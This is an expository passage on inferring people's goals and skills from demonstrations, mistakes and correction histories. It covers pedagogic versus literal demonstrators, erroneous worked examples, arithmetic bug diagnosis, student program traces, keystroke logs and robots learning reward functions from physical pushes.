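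Teaching worked best when the robot treated demonstrations as moderately noisy, because it could not tell many reward functions apart when it treated them as random or perfect.

The teacher in this simulation knew how the robot learned, which most people wouldn't. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, suggests that people may find it easier to perform a task well than to teach it optimally, because teaching also requires thinking about how the robot learns. A program could do some of that work. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) studies how to choose the most informative demonstrations, partly to help people teach robots better.

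### Mistaking an ordinary performance for a lesson

A robot could learn more from someone who is teaching if it took the teaching into account, but it may not know whether the person is teaching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether it is worse to mistake a teacher for someone who is just doing the task, or the reverse.

In one example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and wants to find out whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, someone who is just going somewhere is equally likely to use either, but a teacher would walk on the grass to show that it's allowed. Seeing someone on the pavement is therefore weak evidence that grass is off limits if the person is just walking, and strong evidence if the person is teaching.

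Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely at first, and a teacher walks on the grass 99% of the time when it's allowed. After seeing someone on the pavement, a robot that assumes ordinary behaviour puts the probability that grass is allowed at 1/3, while one that assumes the person is teaching puts it at about 1%. The table gives the average log loss (defined earlier; lower is better). A robot that had seen nothing would score 0.69.

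| What the robot assumes | Person is teaching | Person is just walking |
|---|---|---|
| Person is teaching | 0.03 | 1.16 |
| Person is just walking | 0.21 | 0.48 |

The robot does best when it correctly assumes that the person is teaching, but when that assumption is wrong, it does worse than if it had seen no demonstration. Wrongly assuming that the person is behaving ordinarily does much less harm.

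Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds in any game where the human and the robot share the same score:

1. With a teacher, a robot that expects teaching does at least as well as one that expects ordinary behaviour, because it has the right model.
2. With a robot that expects ordinary behaviour, a teacher does at least as well as someone who isn't teaching, because the teacher has adapted to that robot.
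3. With someone who isn't teaching, a robot that expects ordinary behaviour does at least as well as one that expects teaching, again because it has the right model.

Putting the three steps together, treating a teacher as an ordinary performer can never be worse than treating an ordinary performer as a teacher.

They then tested both assumptions on the paths from the coloured-tile experiment. As the proof predicts, the program that assumed people were teaching did worst when they weren't. More surprisingly, it also did slightly worse than the other program when people were teaching, although that difference could be due to chance.

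One reason is that some people in the teaching group seem not to have taught. The teaching model was the better description of only 70% of the group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the accuracy of the program that assumed teaching fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the other program's accuracy hardly changed. The program that assumed teaching was still more accurate in the simulation, so real people must also have differed from the model in other ways.

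Giving the program a more accurate model of how people behave didn't help. As in Shah and colleagues' grids, a model that predicts behaviour better isn't always better at identifying the goal. Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler robots may be better, because people would find them easier to teach.

### Why a teacher might include a mistake

The demonstrations so far contain detours but no mistakes. Without mistakes, it's harder in the small grid to teach that something is harmful than that it's harmless. A teacher who steps on the orange tile raises the observer's probability that it's harmless from 50% to 85%. Avoiding the tile raises the probability that it's harmful only from 50% to 57%, because people usually take the straight route anyway.

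The teacher could instead step on the orange tile, show that this was wrong and go back, but the observer has to recognise the mistake. If the teacher steps on a harmful tile by accident and carries on, an observer who expects ordinary behaviour will think the tile is 85% likely to be harmless. An observer who expects a teacher with α = 5 will put this at 99.9%, because such a teacher would almost never choose that route if orange were harmful. An unmarked mistake is therefore more misleading when the observer expects teaching than when they expect ordinary behaviour. The teacher could prevent this by saying "Woops!", which also made infants less likely to copy an action.

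Want and Harris (2001), in *Learning from other people's mistakes*, tested whether young children learn more from seeing a mistake and its correction than from seeing only the correct action. Children had to use a stick to push a toy out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. The toy fell into the trap if they pushed from one end but came out if they pushed from the other. Three-year-olds did better if they had seen an adult lose the toy by pushing from the wrong end before pushing from the correct one.

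A child who sees only successful pushes cannot tell that the trap matters. Seeing a mistake shows the child what the adult was avoiding. Unlike the toddlers who watched failed attempts at unfamiliar acts, these children could easily guess that the adult wanted the toy, and they learned from the mistake how to get it.

The benefit may also be unreliable. In *Learning from other's mistakes?*, Horner and Whiten (2007) gave a trap-tube task to 3- and 4-year-old children and to young chimpanzees. Neither group learned faster after seeing mistakes as well as successes, and both found the task difficult. Two of the six chimpanzees eventually worked out a successful strategy but showed no sign of understanding how the trap worked.

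### Watching someone struggle

Mistakes can also help learners in ways other than giving them information. Schunk, Hanson and Cox (1987), in *Peer-Model Attributes and Children's Achievement Behaviors*, showed 80 children a 45-minute video of another child learning to add and subtract fractions from a teacher. The viewers were about 10 or 11 years old, behind in mathematics, and could solve almost no fraction problems.

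In some videos, the child on screen got everything right and said things like "I'm good at these". In others, the child hesitated, made mistakes such as adding 1/4 and 2/4 to get 3/8, and doubted they could do the problems. The teacher gave hints, and the child gradually improved until they did as well as the child in the other videos. All the viewers then had six lessons on fractions.

On a final test of 31 problems, those who had watched the struggling child solved 13.8 on average, compared with 8.6 for those who had watched the smooth performance. The first group also rated their confidence higher, at an average of 86 out of 100 compared with 71, and considered themselves more similar in ability to the child on screen.

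A second experiment, with another 80 children from similar classes, varied the number of children in the video.

| What the viewers watched | Problems solved out of 31 | Confidence out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One child performing smoothly | 7.3 | 63 |
| Three children performing smoothly | 12.3 | 80 |
| One child struggling and improving | 12.7 | 84 |
| Three children struggling and improving | 13.4 | 83 |

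Watching three smooth performances worked about as well as watching one struggling child, so the viewers didn't need to see mistakes. Schunk and colleagues think the videos helped by convincing viewers that they could learn fractions too. We can't tell from the videos how much the mistakes themselves mattered, because the struggling child also talked about paying attention and trying hard.

These effects were large, but Schunk and colleagues warn that they may not apply to children who usually do well, because watching someone struggle could make the task seem harder to them than it is. In an earlier study of subtraction, Schunk and Hanson found no difference between the effects of smooth and struggling models, possibly because the children had already had some success with subtraction.

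### Incorrect worked examples

A *worked example* is a problem with its solution written out. Teachers sometimes also give students incorrect solutions and ask them to find or explain the error. In Durkin's *The Effectiveness Of Comparing Correct and Incorrect Examples* (2009), 74 fourth- and fifth-grade pupils learned about the size of decimals. Some compared correct solutions with incorrect ones, and the others compared pairs of correct solutions. Those who saw incorrect solutions learned the correct procedures and remembered the main ideas better. Durkin published this work with Bethany Rittle-Johnson in 2012.

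This is a fair test of what mistakes add, because both groups compared examples. Many trials compare incorrect examples with ordinary practice, which makes it harder to tell whether the mistakes caused the result. In *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system* (Adams, McLaren and colleagues, 2014), some of the 208 middle-school students corrected a fictional student's mistakes with decimals, while the others solved the same kind of problems themselves. The students who corrected mistakes did better on a delayed test. *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning* (2020) found no significant difference from adding incorrect examples to a computer tutor that undergraduates used for fractions.

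*A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 177 results from 42 papers and found that incorrect examples had a small average advantage, 0.136 standard deviations, over correct examples or problem solving. If test scores follow a bell curve, this would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Incorrect examples helped more when students received an explanation of the error or were asked to explain it themselves.

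A student who doesn't know why a solution is wrong may learn the wrong method from it, so prior knowledge should affect whether incorrect solutions help. In experiments on probability, Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl found in 2007 that a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions helped students who already knew a fair amount apply their knowledge to new kinds of problems. Students who knew little did better with correct solutions alone, unless the researchers pointed out the errors. In *The Effectiveness of Incorrect Examples and Comparison When Learning About Decimal Magnitude* (2012), Durkin raises a similar concern that incorrect examples could overwhelm students who know little.

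Other studies don't fit this pattern. Barbieri and Booth (2016) found that incorrect examples were especially helpful to students with little prior knowledge, perhaps because they drew attention to common errors. Stark, Kopp and Fischer (2011) gave 153 medical students worked examples of diagnosis, with or without errors. Regardless of students' prior knowledge, the errors helped mainly when students also received detailed feedback rather than just the correct answer.

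The results may conflict partly because explanations can substitute for prior knowledge. A student who already understands the topic can work out why a solution is wrong, and one who doesn't can still learn why if someone explains it. Students with little prior knowledge also have more misconceptions to correct, so a well-explained mistake could help them most. This would account for all three findings, but the studies also differed in subject, age and teaching method. The University of Maine at Presque Isle's *Wrong answers, right learning*, which summarises a review of 40 studies, also lists prior knowledge, task difficulty and the help students receive among the factors that determine whether mistakes are useful.

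Correct examples can work well by themselves. A 2023 meta-analysis of worked examples in mathematics found an average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations. According to the education blog Learning and the Brain, students didn't need to see incorrect examples as well to benefit. The 0.48 figure isn't directly comparable with 0.136, because it measures what worked examples add to other teaching, not what mistakes add to worked examples.

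### Learning a skill and learning a goal

The students in these trials already knew they were supposed to get the right answer, and the tests measured how well they could do it. Finding out what someone wants is a different task, and not all of the benefits would carry over. Much of the benefit in Schunk and colleagues' experiments may have come from students' greater confidence, which a program that infers reward functions doesn't need.

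The benefit of ruling something out is more likely to carry over. A pupil who thinks that 0.25 is larger than 0.7, because 25 is larger than 7, can still get many other comparisons right with the same rule. An incorrect example shows that the rule is wrong, much as a detour over an orange tile shows that orange is harmless. In both cases, the more usual examples fit more than one explanation, and the learner has to choose between them. But this is an analogy. A direct test would show participants demonstrations made to teach, with and without a clearly marked mistake, and ask them what the teacher's goal was.

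The manager teaching a trainee to write tactfully could try this with the email. Suppose the manager types "which you have already moved twice" and crosses it out. The trainee can see that the words were a mistake, but not whether they were rude or just unnecessary. The manager would make the reason clear by saying "that sounds like blame."

*Show or Tell?* (2020) describes a game in which people taught each other through either demonstrations or language. Demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance, but teaching through language suffered more when the teacher and the learner didn't perceive the same things. Similarly, the manager's comment helps only if the trainee knows which words it refers to, and the crossing-out shows which ones.

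## What students' errors and program histories reveal

A teacher marking homework usually sees a mistake but not the reason for it. A child who answers 26 to 52 − 38 may have been careless, or may be following a faulty rule, such as subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column, whichever is on top.

A child who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column gets 43 for 68 − 25, which is correct because the larger digit is on top in both columns. On 52 − 38, the child takes 2 from 8 and 3 from 5 and gets 26 instead of 14. A page of problems like the first would not help the teacher find the mistake. If the child also answers 56 to 91 − 47 and 46 to 63 − 29, carelessness is no longer a good explanation.

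### Finding the rule behind the answers

In *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) present a method for finding the faulty procedure behind a student's wrong answers. They describe a correct procedure as a network of smaller skills, change one skill, and check whether the altered procedure gives the same wrong answers as the student. They call the altered part a *bug*, as in a computer program.

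One student answered 1,345 to 328 + 917. The student added 8 and 7, wrote 5 and carried 1, then correctly got 4 in the next column. But the student added the carried 1 again in the last column, so 3 + 9 became 13. A child who keeps track of carrying on their fingers could make this mistake by forgetting to fold the finger back down.

Whenever a column added up to more than 9, another student wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other one. For much of the school year, his teacher thought his errors were random. Asked how long a family's trip would be if they had driven 2,975 miles and had 1,828 to go, he correctly decided to add the numbers, but got 3,191 instead of 4,803. He had done the sum on a scratch sheet, so the teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he also had trouble with word problems.

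The scratch sheet would have corrected that impression, but the researchers found the bug without it because his answers to ordinary additions contained a suspicious number of 1s. A large enough set of finished answers can reveal a procedure that no single answer does.

Brown and Burton published a fuller account in 1978, and their programs BUGGY and DEBUGGY later analysed the work of thousands of students. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) attribute a bug to a student only if it reproduces the student's answers to an entire test, digit by digit, which random errors would be very unlikely to do. They treat slips separately.

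### Choosing a problem that separates the rules

How much an answer reveals depends on the problem. The table shows the answers that four faulty procedures from Brown and VanLehn's catalogue produce on three subtraction problems.

| Procedure | 68 − 25 | 52 − 38 | 207 − 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 43 | 14 | 79 |
| Take the smaller digit from the larger | 43 | 26 | 121 |
| Write 0 when the top digit is too small | 43 | 20 | 100 |
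| Add ten to the top digit without taking 1 from the next column | 43 | 24 | 189 |
| When borrowing from 0, change it to 9 and stop there | 43 | 14 | 179 |

The first problem separates none of them. The second separates three of the bugs but not the last, which causes errors only when the problem requires borrowing from a zero. The third produces five different answers.

Two faulty rules sometimes produce the same wrong answer. *Probe Before You Preach* (Xu and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a student who says (−2)² is −4. The student may have squared the 2 and kept the minus sign, or may have multiplied −2 by 2. If the two explanations are equally likely, someone who sees only the answer can pick the right one half the time at best. Asking for (−3)² would help, because the first rule gives −9 and the second gives −6. Asking for (−2)³ could be misleading, because the first rule gives the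 correct answer, −8.

A line of working such as "−2 × 2" would show how the student got the answer, without another question. A language model given only the problem and the answer would not be able to establish this, however long its explanation. Xu and Yu prove this from the principle that processing an answer further doesn't add information about the student who gave it. The same principle limits what a finished output can reveal.

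### Where faulty procedures come from

Brown and VanLehn wanted to explain why students have these particular bugs and not others. In their theory, a student who is missing part of a procedure gets stuck and improvises. They generate bugs like this:

1. Write the correct procedure as a list of rules and delete one, such as the rule for borrowing when the top digit is too small.
2. Follow the remaining rules until they call for something impossible, such as taking 8 from 2. This is an *impasse*.
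3. Try a *repair*. The student might skip the column, give up on the problem, swap the two digits, or go back to counting. Someone who has two apples and loses eight has none left, so counting gives 0.
4. Reject any repair that makes the work look wrong, for example by leaving a gap in the middle of the answer.

Swapping the digits produces the smaller-from-larger bug. In other cases, one repair leads to another impasse. A student who can't borrow from a zero might give up on borrowing, return to the original column, find that the top digit is still too small, and swap the digits.

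The theory generates eleven different procedures from three deletions and four repairs. Three leave gaps in the answer, so the last step rejects them. Brown and VanLehn had seen students use all of the other eight. But they had also seen one of the three rejected procedures, so the rule about gaps, which is meant to exclude an absurd bug, also excludes a real one. They also acknowledge that their account of what students are missing is less adequate than their account of the repairs.

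The theory suggests that the working might be worth keeping because a finished answer of 26 doesn't show whether the child got stuck. A child who has always believed the wrong rule, that the digits can be swapped, may write 26 without hesitation. One who is missing the right rule may start to borrow, stop, and then swap the digits as a newly invented repair. The two children may need different help.

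### Inferring skills from the steps

Algebra students write down intermediate steps, which a program can use as evidence. *Diagnosing Algebra Understanding via Inverse Planning* (Rafferty and Griffiths, 2014) gives the example of a student who turns 2x + 3 = 6 into 2x = 6 + 3, moving the 3 across without changing its sign. If the student had written only the final answer, 4.5, a teacher would have to consider whether the student had misunderstood the rule or made an arithmetic mistake.

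Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths, in *Using Inverse Planning for Personalized Feedback*, use Bayes' rule to estimate six features of a student. Four concern algebra: moving terms, dividing by a coefficient, multiplying out brackets, and combining terms. The others are accuracy in arithmetic and how efficiently the student plans. The program assumes that the student chooses each step with probability

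P(step | equation, skills) ∝ exp(β × value of the step to someone with those skills).

A step is more valuable if the student would expect it to lead to a solution quickly. This is the same noisily rational model, and β measures planning. But here the observer already knows the goal, which is to solve the equation in as few steps as possible, and uses the behaviour to infer the student's skills.

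The researchers tested the method with 164 adults recruited online, who solved 24 equations before and after about an hour of extra teaching. A randomly chosen half were assigned to practise the skill the program rated weakest, while the rest practised a random skill. Overall, the average score rose from 12.4 to 16.6, and targeting the weakest skill made no reliable difference.

Targeted practice did seem to help the 51% of participants who had mastered some skills but not others. They solved 5.3 more equations after it and 3.0 more after random practice. This makes sense, since targeting can't help much when someone is good or bad at every skill. But the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used a slightly stricter definition of mastery. In a 2020 paper, the same three researchers reported that the program's assessments were consistent with those of experienced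 algebra teachers.

*Interpreting freeform equation solving* reports that the program's confidence was about as high when students could write any steps they liked, right or wrong, as when they used a more structured interface.

### Knowing what a student believes is not knowing what they want

All these methods take the student's goal for granted and recover only beliefs and procedures, which makes the problem much easier. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that behaviour alone can't separate someone's goal from the way they pursue it, but a researcher who assumes the goal only has to work out how the person pursues it. We may not be able to tell a child's goal from an answer of 26, because a child who wants the right answer, one who wants to please the teacher and one who wants to get to lunch may all write it.

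When the assumed goal is wrong, the diagnosis can be wrong too. Rafferty and colleagues' program assigns a low planning score to a student who gives up on several equations. The student may have tried hard and got lost, or may have stopped caring. The researchers left planning out of their targeted lessons partly because improving it might require help with motivation as well as algebra.

### How much the working adds

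In *MalruleLib*, Chen, Liu and Sonkar (2026) measured what an observer gains from seeing a student's steps as well as the answer. They wrote programs that carry out 101 faulty procedures described in education research, and used them to generate the work of simulated students. Nine language models each saw one wrong solution and had to predict the same student's answer to another problem.

Suppose a student evaluates √(x² + 25) at x = 8 and gets 13, because the student thinks the square root of a sum is the sum of the square roots. If we asked this student how far you are from home after walking 8 blocks east and 3 north, we would expect the answer 11, although the true distance is about 8.5 blocks.

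| What the model saw | Same type of problem | Different type of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer only | 56.1% | 40.5% |
| Wrong answer and steps | 64.6% | 46.5% |

On different types of problem, the steps helped eight of the nine models, but the accuracy of the ninth, Qwen3-4B, fell from 39.1% to 34.6%. The steps contained everything in the answer and more, so the problem was how this model used them.

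Describing the faulty rule in words, without an example, worked less well than either, with an average accuracy of 32.3%. A single worked mistake can evidently convey a procedure better than a description can. But the imaginary students followed their rules perfectly, while real students also make slips, change methods and leave out steps. The gain from real students' working could be smaller, because it is messier, or larger, because it may contain hesitations and corrections that the imaginary students never produce.

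### Training on 3.8 million program histories

A much larger study, *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces* (Ross, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), uses programs by real students on Pencil Code, a free website where students learn to code by making drawings, music and games. Each trace contains a student's anonymous identifier, a title such as "snowman", and every version of the program that the student ran, with the time. The traces cover 2015 to 2024 and come from more than a million students.

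The researchers trained small language models on three versions of this material:

- real traces, with all the versions in order
- last programs only
- synthetic traces, which start from the last program and invent a history in which the student adds lines without ever deleting or changing any

Traces contain more text than last programs, so a model might learn more from them for that reason alone. To rule this out, the researchers also trained models on smaller sets of real and synthetic traces, with the same number of unique *tokens* (the chunks of text that a language model processes) as the last programs. Every model learned a list of 768 numbers to represent each student.

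In the main test, the researchers gave a model a student's identifier and a program title, and asked it to write the program. The test had four versions, depending on whether the student and the title had appeared in the training data. Even when both had appeared, the model had never seen that student's program with that title. The researchers scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words two texts share, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match.

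GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, produced final programs closer to the students' own when trained on real traces than when trained on synthetic ones. These programs were only about as close as those from the model trained on last programs, but they were more varied, even when the amounts of training text were equal.

Real traces did better with OLMo-2, a model with 1 billion parameters. The table gives BLEU scores for training sets of equal size.

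| What was new to the model | Last programs only | Real traces |
|---|---|---|
| Only the combination of student and title | 0.262 | 0.284 |
| The student | 0.246 | 0.276 |
| The title | 0.042 | 0.059 |

The margins of uncertainty are 0.013 for each score in the first two rows, and 0.005 and 0.006 for the two scores in the third. They overlap only in the first row. Ross and colleagues don't report scores for this model when both the student and the title were new. They suggest that the advantage of traces grows with model size, but two models are not much evidence for a trend.

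The model trained on traces still did better, even though the other model had trained only on the kind of program the test asked for. Earlier versions of a program apparently help a model learn how the final ones fit together. The very low scores in the last row show how much both models relied on the title, the closest thing in the data to a statement of the goal.

This result concerns what a model learns from other traces. It doesn't quite answer whether a trace reveals a goal better than a finished program does, because neither model was given any of the student's work on the program it had to write.

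### What the models learned about students

The researchers also checked what the 768 numbers for each student contained. Using 2,000 students with at least 20 traces each, they trained a simple program, called a *probe*, to predict a student's average behaviour from the numbers alone. The behaviours included how much time students spent, how many comments they wrote and how often they moved away from their final program. The trace model's numbers gave better predictions than the last-program model's on every measure except the year.

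This was true even for features that appear in finished programs, such as how often a student used a particular command. The last-program model could have learned these features, so the traces must have helped in some way other than recording facts that the finished work left out.

In another test, the probe used the trace model's representation of an unfinished trace. It predicted better than chance how many more attempts the student would make, how much longer they would spend, how far the current program was from the final one, and whether the final one would run. Adding information about who the student was improved most of these predictions, but not the prediction of whether the final program would run.

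Traces also helped repair broken programs. When a student's program failed to run, the trace model continued the history to a working program more than 60% of the time. A model trained on synthetic traces did so about 40% to 45% of the time, and adding deletions to the synthetic traces hardly changed this. Random deletions aren't much like corrections, since real students are more likely to make mistakes in some parts of a program than in others.

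The researchers then replaced each student's numbers with those of a particularly strong student. The repaired programs were more likely to run but less like what the original students went on to write. An observer who assumed that every student wanted only a working program would have counted this as a pure improvement.

### When the last program is not the goal

Ross and colleagues use the term *goal backtracking* for changes that move a student's program away from its final version. They measure the distance between two programs by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. A student's backtracking ratio is the fraction of their changes that increase the distance to the final version.

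Suppose a student draws a snowman's body, adds a head, adds a hat, deletes the hat, and colours the background blue. Deleting the hat counts as progress, so only one of the five changes, adding the hat, moves away from the final program, and the ratio is 0.2.

But the student may have wanted a hat and deleted it because it kept appearing beside the snowman's head. In that case, adding the hat was progress and deleting it was the step back. The ratio is still 0.2, but the wrong change was counted as the step back.

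The measure fails here because it uses the last program as the goal, which may not be what the student was aiming for. A student may stop when the lesson ends, settle for something easier, or get a better idea halfway through. The abandoned hat might be the best evidence of what the student originally wanted, but it counts as a detour under this measure. Even when the last program does match the student's goal, tidying up the code can temporarily increase the distance to it while the student is still working toward that goal.

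This also limits what the study can show about goals. If the finished program is the goal by definition, the history can help predict that program but can't show that the student wanted something else. To find out whether they did, researchers would have to ask students what they were trying to make, ideally before they started.

### Including the grader's responses

The Pencil Code traces record what students ran but not the results they saw. In *Teaching Language Models How to Code Like Learners*, Koutcheme, Leinonen and Hellas (2026) study a Python course in which an automatic grader responded to each submission. They trained models to continue a student's sequence of attempts, either from the code alone or from the code and the grader's responses.

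The responses can explain a change that would otherwise look arbitrary. In one of their examples, a student calculating an average starts the total at the first number in the list instead of zero, so the program counts that number twice. The grader reports that the program passed one test out of eight, and the student changes the starting total to zero. Someone who saw only the two versions would know what changed, but not what alerted the student to the problem.

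The models learned from 1,762 sequences by 448 students, then predicted up to five submissions ahead in 1,000 sequences from a later year. *Coverage* is the share of students' real submissions for which the model produced a corresponding prediction. It falls when a model reaches a perfect solution while the student is still making mistakes. The other two measures compare the grades and the code of the real and predicted submissions, where 1 is a perfect match.

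| Model | Trained on | Coverage | Similarity of grades | Similarity of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Code only | 0.918 | 0.763 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3-4B | Code and grader's responses | 0.922 | 0.782 | 0.704 |
| Qwen3-8B | Code only | 0.921 | 0.785 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-8B | Code and grader's responses | 0.921 | 0.793 | 0.718 |
| Qwen3-4B | No student data | 0.528 | 0.690 | 0.491 |
| GPT-5-mini | No student data | 0.340 | 0.549 | 0.433 |

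Including the responses helped a little or made no difference. Koutcheme and colleagues didn't test whether the gains could be due to chance. But the comparison slightly favored the code-only models, which could use the space taken up by the responses for more of the student's earlier attempts.

The models without student data were told to behave like beginners but tended to jump to correct answers. GPT-5-mini was the best programmer in the table but imitated students least well. It behaved as if students went straight to the goal of the exercise. Nearly all the students eventually got full marks, so they differ from one another and from GPT-5-mini mainly in how they reached a correct answer rather than in their final grades.

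Further training with preference pairs made the models more realistic, raising coverage to 0.982 for the smaller model and 0.957 for the larger one. In each pair, the preferred program was the student's actual next submission, and the other was a later submission by the same student with a different grade. The models therefore learned to favour an earlier and often worse program over a later one. Burke and colleagues, who wanted to know what the person with the ultrasound probe was looking for, assumed that later attempts were preferable to earlier ones. Which ordering is appropriate depends on whether the aim is to imitate people or to help them get what they want.

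A grader also affects whose goal the corrections reveal. A student who rewrites a program until it passes all eight tests is working to the grader's standard. If the student then chooses clearer variable names, which earns no marks, that change is better evidence of what the student cares about.

### Pauses and revisions in writing

Pencil Code saved a program only when the student ran it, so its records omit anything typed and deleted between runs. Writing researchers use *keystroke loggers*, which record every key press and when it happened. From these logs, a researcher can recover a reproach that the writer deleted from an email and measure how long the writer paused before deleting it.

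Many researchers have used keystroke logs to test whether the writing process predicts the quality of the text. Laura Allen and colleagues reported in 2016 that keystroke measures accounted for 76% of the variation in undergraduates' essay scores. But students who press more keys usually write longer essays, and longer essays tend to score higher, so some of this information would be available from the finished essay alone.

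Rianne Conijn and colleagues later used 54 keystroke measures to try to predict the grades of summaries written by people learning English. None of their models for predicting the exact grade did better than a simple baseline. Models that tried to identify students who needed help scored at most 0.57, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect identification scores 1. The relationship between keystrokes and grades also changed as the writing went on, so a pause near the beginning may not mean the same as one near the end.

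The task also affects how much people revise. In a 2019 study, Conijn and colleagues compared copying a text with writing an email or an academic summary. The average time between key presses stayed much the same, but the number of revisions and the total time differed. Someone who revises a lot may therefore be doing a harder task, rather than caring more about the result.

What a writer changes is better evidence of intent than how many changes the writer makes. In 1981, Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte distinguished changes to the surface of a text, such as spelling or wording, from changes to its meaning. Correcting "Thrusday" shows only that the writer wanted to spell the word properly, as almost any writer would. Removing "which you have already moved twice" from an email to a colleague changes what the colleague will learn, so it helps narrow down what the writer wanted.

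Mid-sentence revisions are harder to interpret because the observer doesn't know how the sentence would have ended. If a writer typed "which you have" and then deleted it, the next words might have been "already moved twice" or "kindly offered to host". Pauses are even more ambiguous, since a writer who stops for ten seconds may be choosing a tactful phrase, rereading the last paragraph or answering the door.

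Some researchers therefore replay the recording to the writer soon afterwards and ask what they were thinking at each point. Watching the replay helps the writer remember changes they might have forgotten and explain the reasons for them, which the log doesn't contain. People can still misremember or invent their reasons, but if a writer says "I didn't want to sound annoyed" while watching the reproach disappear, the researcher can check that explanation against the recorded change.

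## Correcting a robot: the sequence of pushes and the final path

People can correct a robot by pushing it, for example when its arm is about to carry a cup of coffee over a laptop. Robots that work near people usually give way to a push and then return to their planned path, so the person has to keep pushing. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues point out in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) that the push is also evidence that the robot has the wrong goal, and that the robot could use it to do the rest of the task differently.

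### From a push to a reward function

In their method, the robot's reward function is a weighted sum of features of its path, such as the height of the cup above the table and its distance from the laptop. The robot can measure the features but doesn't know how much the person cares about each. It learns from a push like this:

1. It works out what path the person seems to have had in mind. The push moves only one point, so the robot bends the rest of the planned path to pass smoothly through the new point, keeping the start and end fixed.
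2. It assumes that the person prefers the bent path to the planned one, after allowing for the effort of pushing:

   P(bent path | planned path, goal) ∝ exp(reward of bent path − λ × (size of change)²),

   where λ sets how much people dislike effort.
3. It changes its weights:

   new weights = old weights + α × (features of bent path − features of planned path),

   where α sets how much it learns from one push.
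4. It plans the rest of the task again with the new weights.

Step 3 has no effort term because the push took the same effort whatever the goal, so the term cancels out when the robot compares goals.

Suppose the two features, height and distance from the laptop, both run from 0 to 1, α = 1, and both weights start at zero. The planned path has a height of 0.6 and a distance of 0.2. The person pushes the arm away from the laptop and the arm dips slightly, so the bent path has a height of 0.5 and a distance of 0.5. The weight on distance rises to 0.3 and the weight on height falls to −0.1. The robot's new plan keeps the cup further from the laptop and a little lower. Because the robot has changed its weights as well as its path, it will also avoid a second laptop further along.

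Losey and colleagues tested this with ten people and a robot arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or took it over a laptop. Participants pushed with less force and for less time when the robot learned from them than when it returned to its plan. Their average rating of how well the robot understood what they wanted rose from 1.7 to 5.1 out of 7, although they didn't find it any more predictable. The researchers had shown participants the path to aim for, so the study didn't test how well the method works when people have their own goals.

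Even in step 1, the robot has to guess what the person meant. Suppose someone moves the midpoint of a path by 10 cm. The robot could move only that point, which would put a sudden jerk in the path, or it could spread the change, so that a point a quarter of the way along moves by 5 cm. In *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections* (Zhang and Dragan, 2018), 26 people corrected a robot arm one point at a time. They thought spreading the change matched their intentions better, and it led to paths closer to the assigned goal. In simulations with many objects of many kinds, however, it lost its advantage because bending more of the path changed its distance from objects unrelated to the correction.

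### What each kind of feedback can show

Jeon and colleagues treat a push, like several other signals, as a choice from a set of options. A reward function scores only paths, so each option has to correspond to a path.

| Signal | Options | What the choice shows |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | This path is at least as good as all the others |
| Comparison | The two paths on display | One path is better than the other |
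| Push | Every push possible at that moment, each standing for a bent path | This bent path is at least as good as the others |
| Switching off | Stopping here or letting the robot carry on | Standing still is better than the rest of the plan |

Switching the robot off as it nears the laptop shows that the plan was bad, but not which way the arm should have gone. A push would show the direction. Comparing two paths that end in the same place, as in the nudge around the rug described earlier, shows nothing about where the person wants the robot to finish.

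The options also affect what the robot learns from a single push. If it assumes the person could have pushed by any amount, then a push of 5 cm suggests that 10 cm would have been too far. If it only compares the new path with the old one, it learns that 5 cm was an improvement but not whether 10 cm would have been better.

People usually choose which kind of feedback to give, and Jeon and colleagues suggest that this choice is further evidence. A person who switches the robot off when they could have nudged it probably didn't think a nudge would be enough.

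### Three readings of the same pushes

Losey and colleagues' method treats every push as separate evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a task where this goes wrong. Two robot arms are carrying a full bag of groceries towards a wet part of a table. The person wants the bag on the other side, without knocking over a hat or squeezing or stretching the bag, but can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves one arm the right way but pulls the bag out of shape. The person then pushes the other arm in the same direction to restore the bag's shape.

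Li and colleagues compare three ways to interpret these pushes: taking each push by itself (*independent*), comparing the last path with the original one (*final*), and considering all the pushes together (*sequence*).

The simple update rule shows the problem with the first two. A path scores 1 for "right place" if it takes the bag to the correct side, and 1 for "stretched" if it pulls the bag out of shape. The original plan scores 0 and 0, the path after the first push 1 and 1, and the path after the second 1 and 0. After the first push, the robot gives stretching a positive weight, as though the person wanted it. The second push brings this weight back to zero, leaving the robot indifferent to the bag's shape. Comparing only the first and last paths gives the same result, because the bag is unstretched in both.

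For the sequence reading, Li and colleagues score the whole series with a quantity they call *accumulated evidence*:

D = Σ δ^(K−t) × R(path after push t) − γ × Σ (force of push t)²,

where the sums run over all K pushes, R is the reward under the goal in question, δ reduces the importance of earlier paths, and γ sets the cost of effort. The probability of the pushes is then approximately

P(pushes | goal) ≈ exp(D) / exp(D*),

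where D* is the highest score that a person with that goal could have achieved with K pushes. A program calculates D* in advance for each possible goal.

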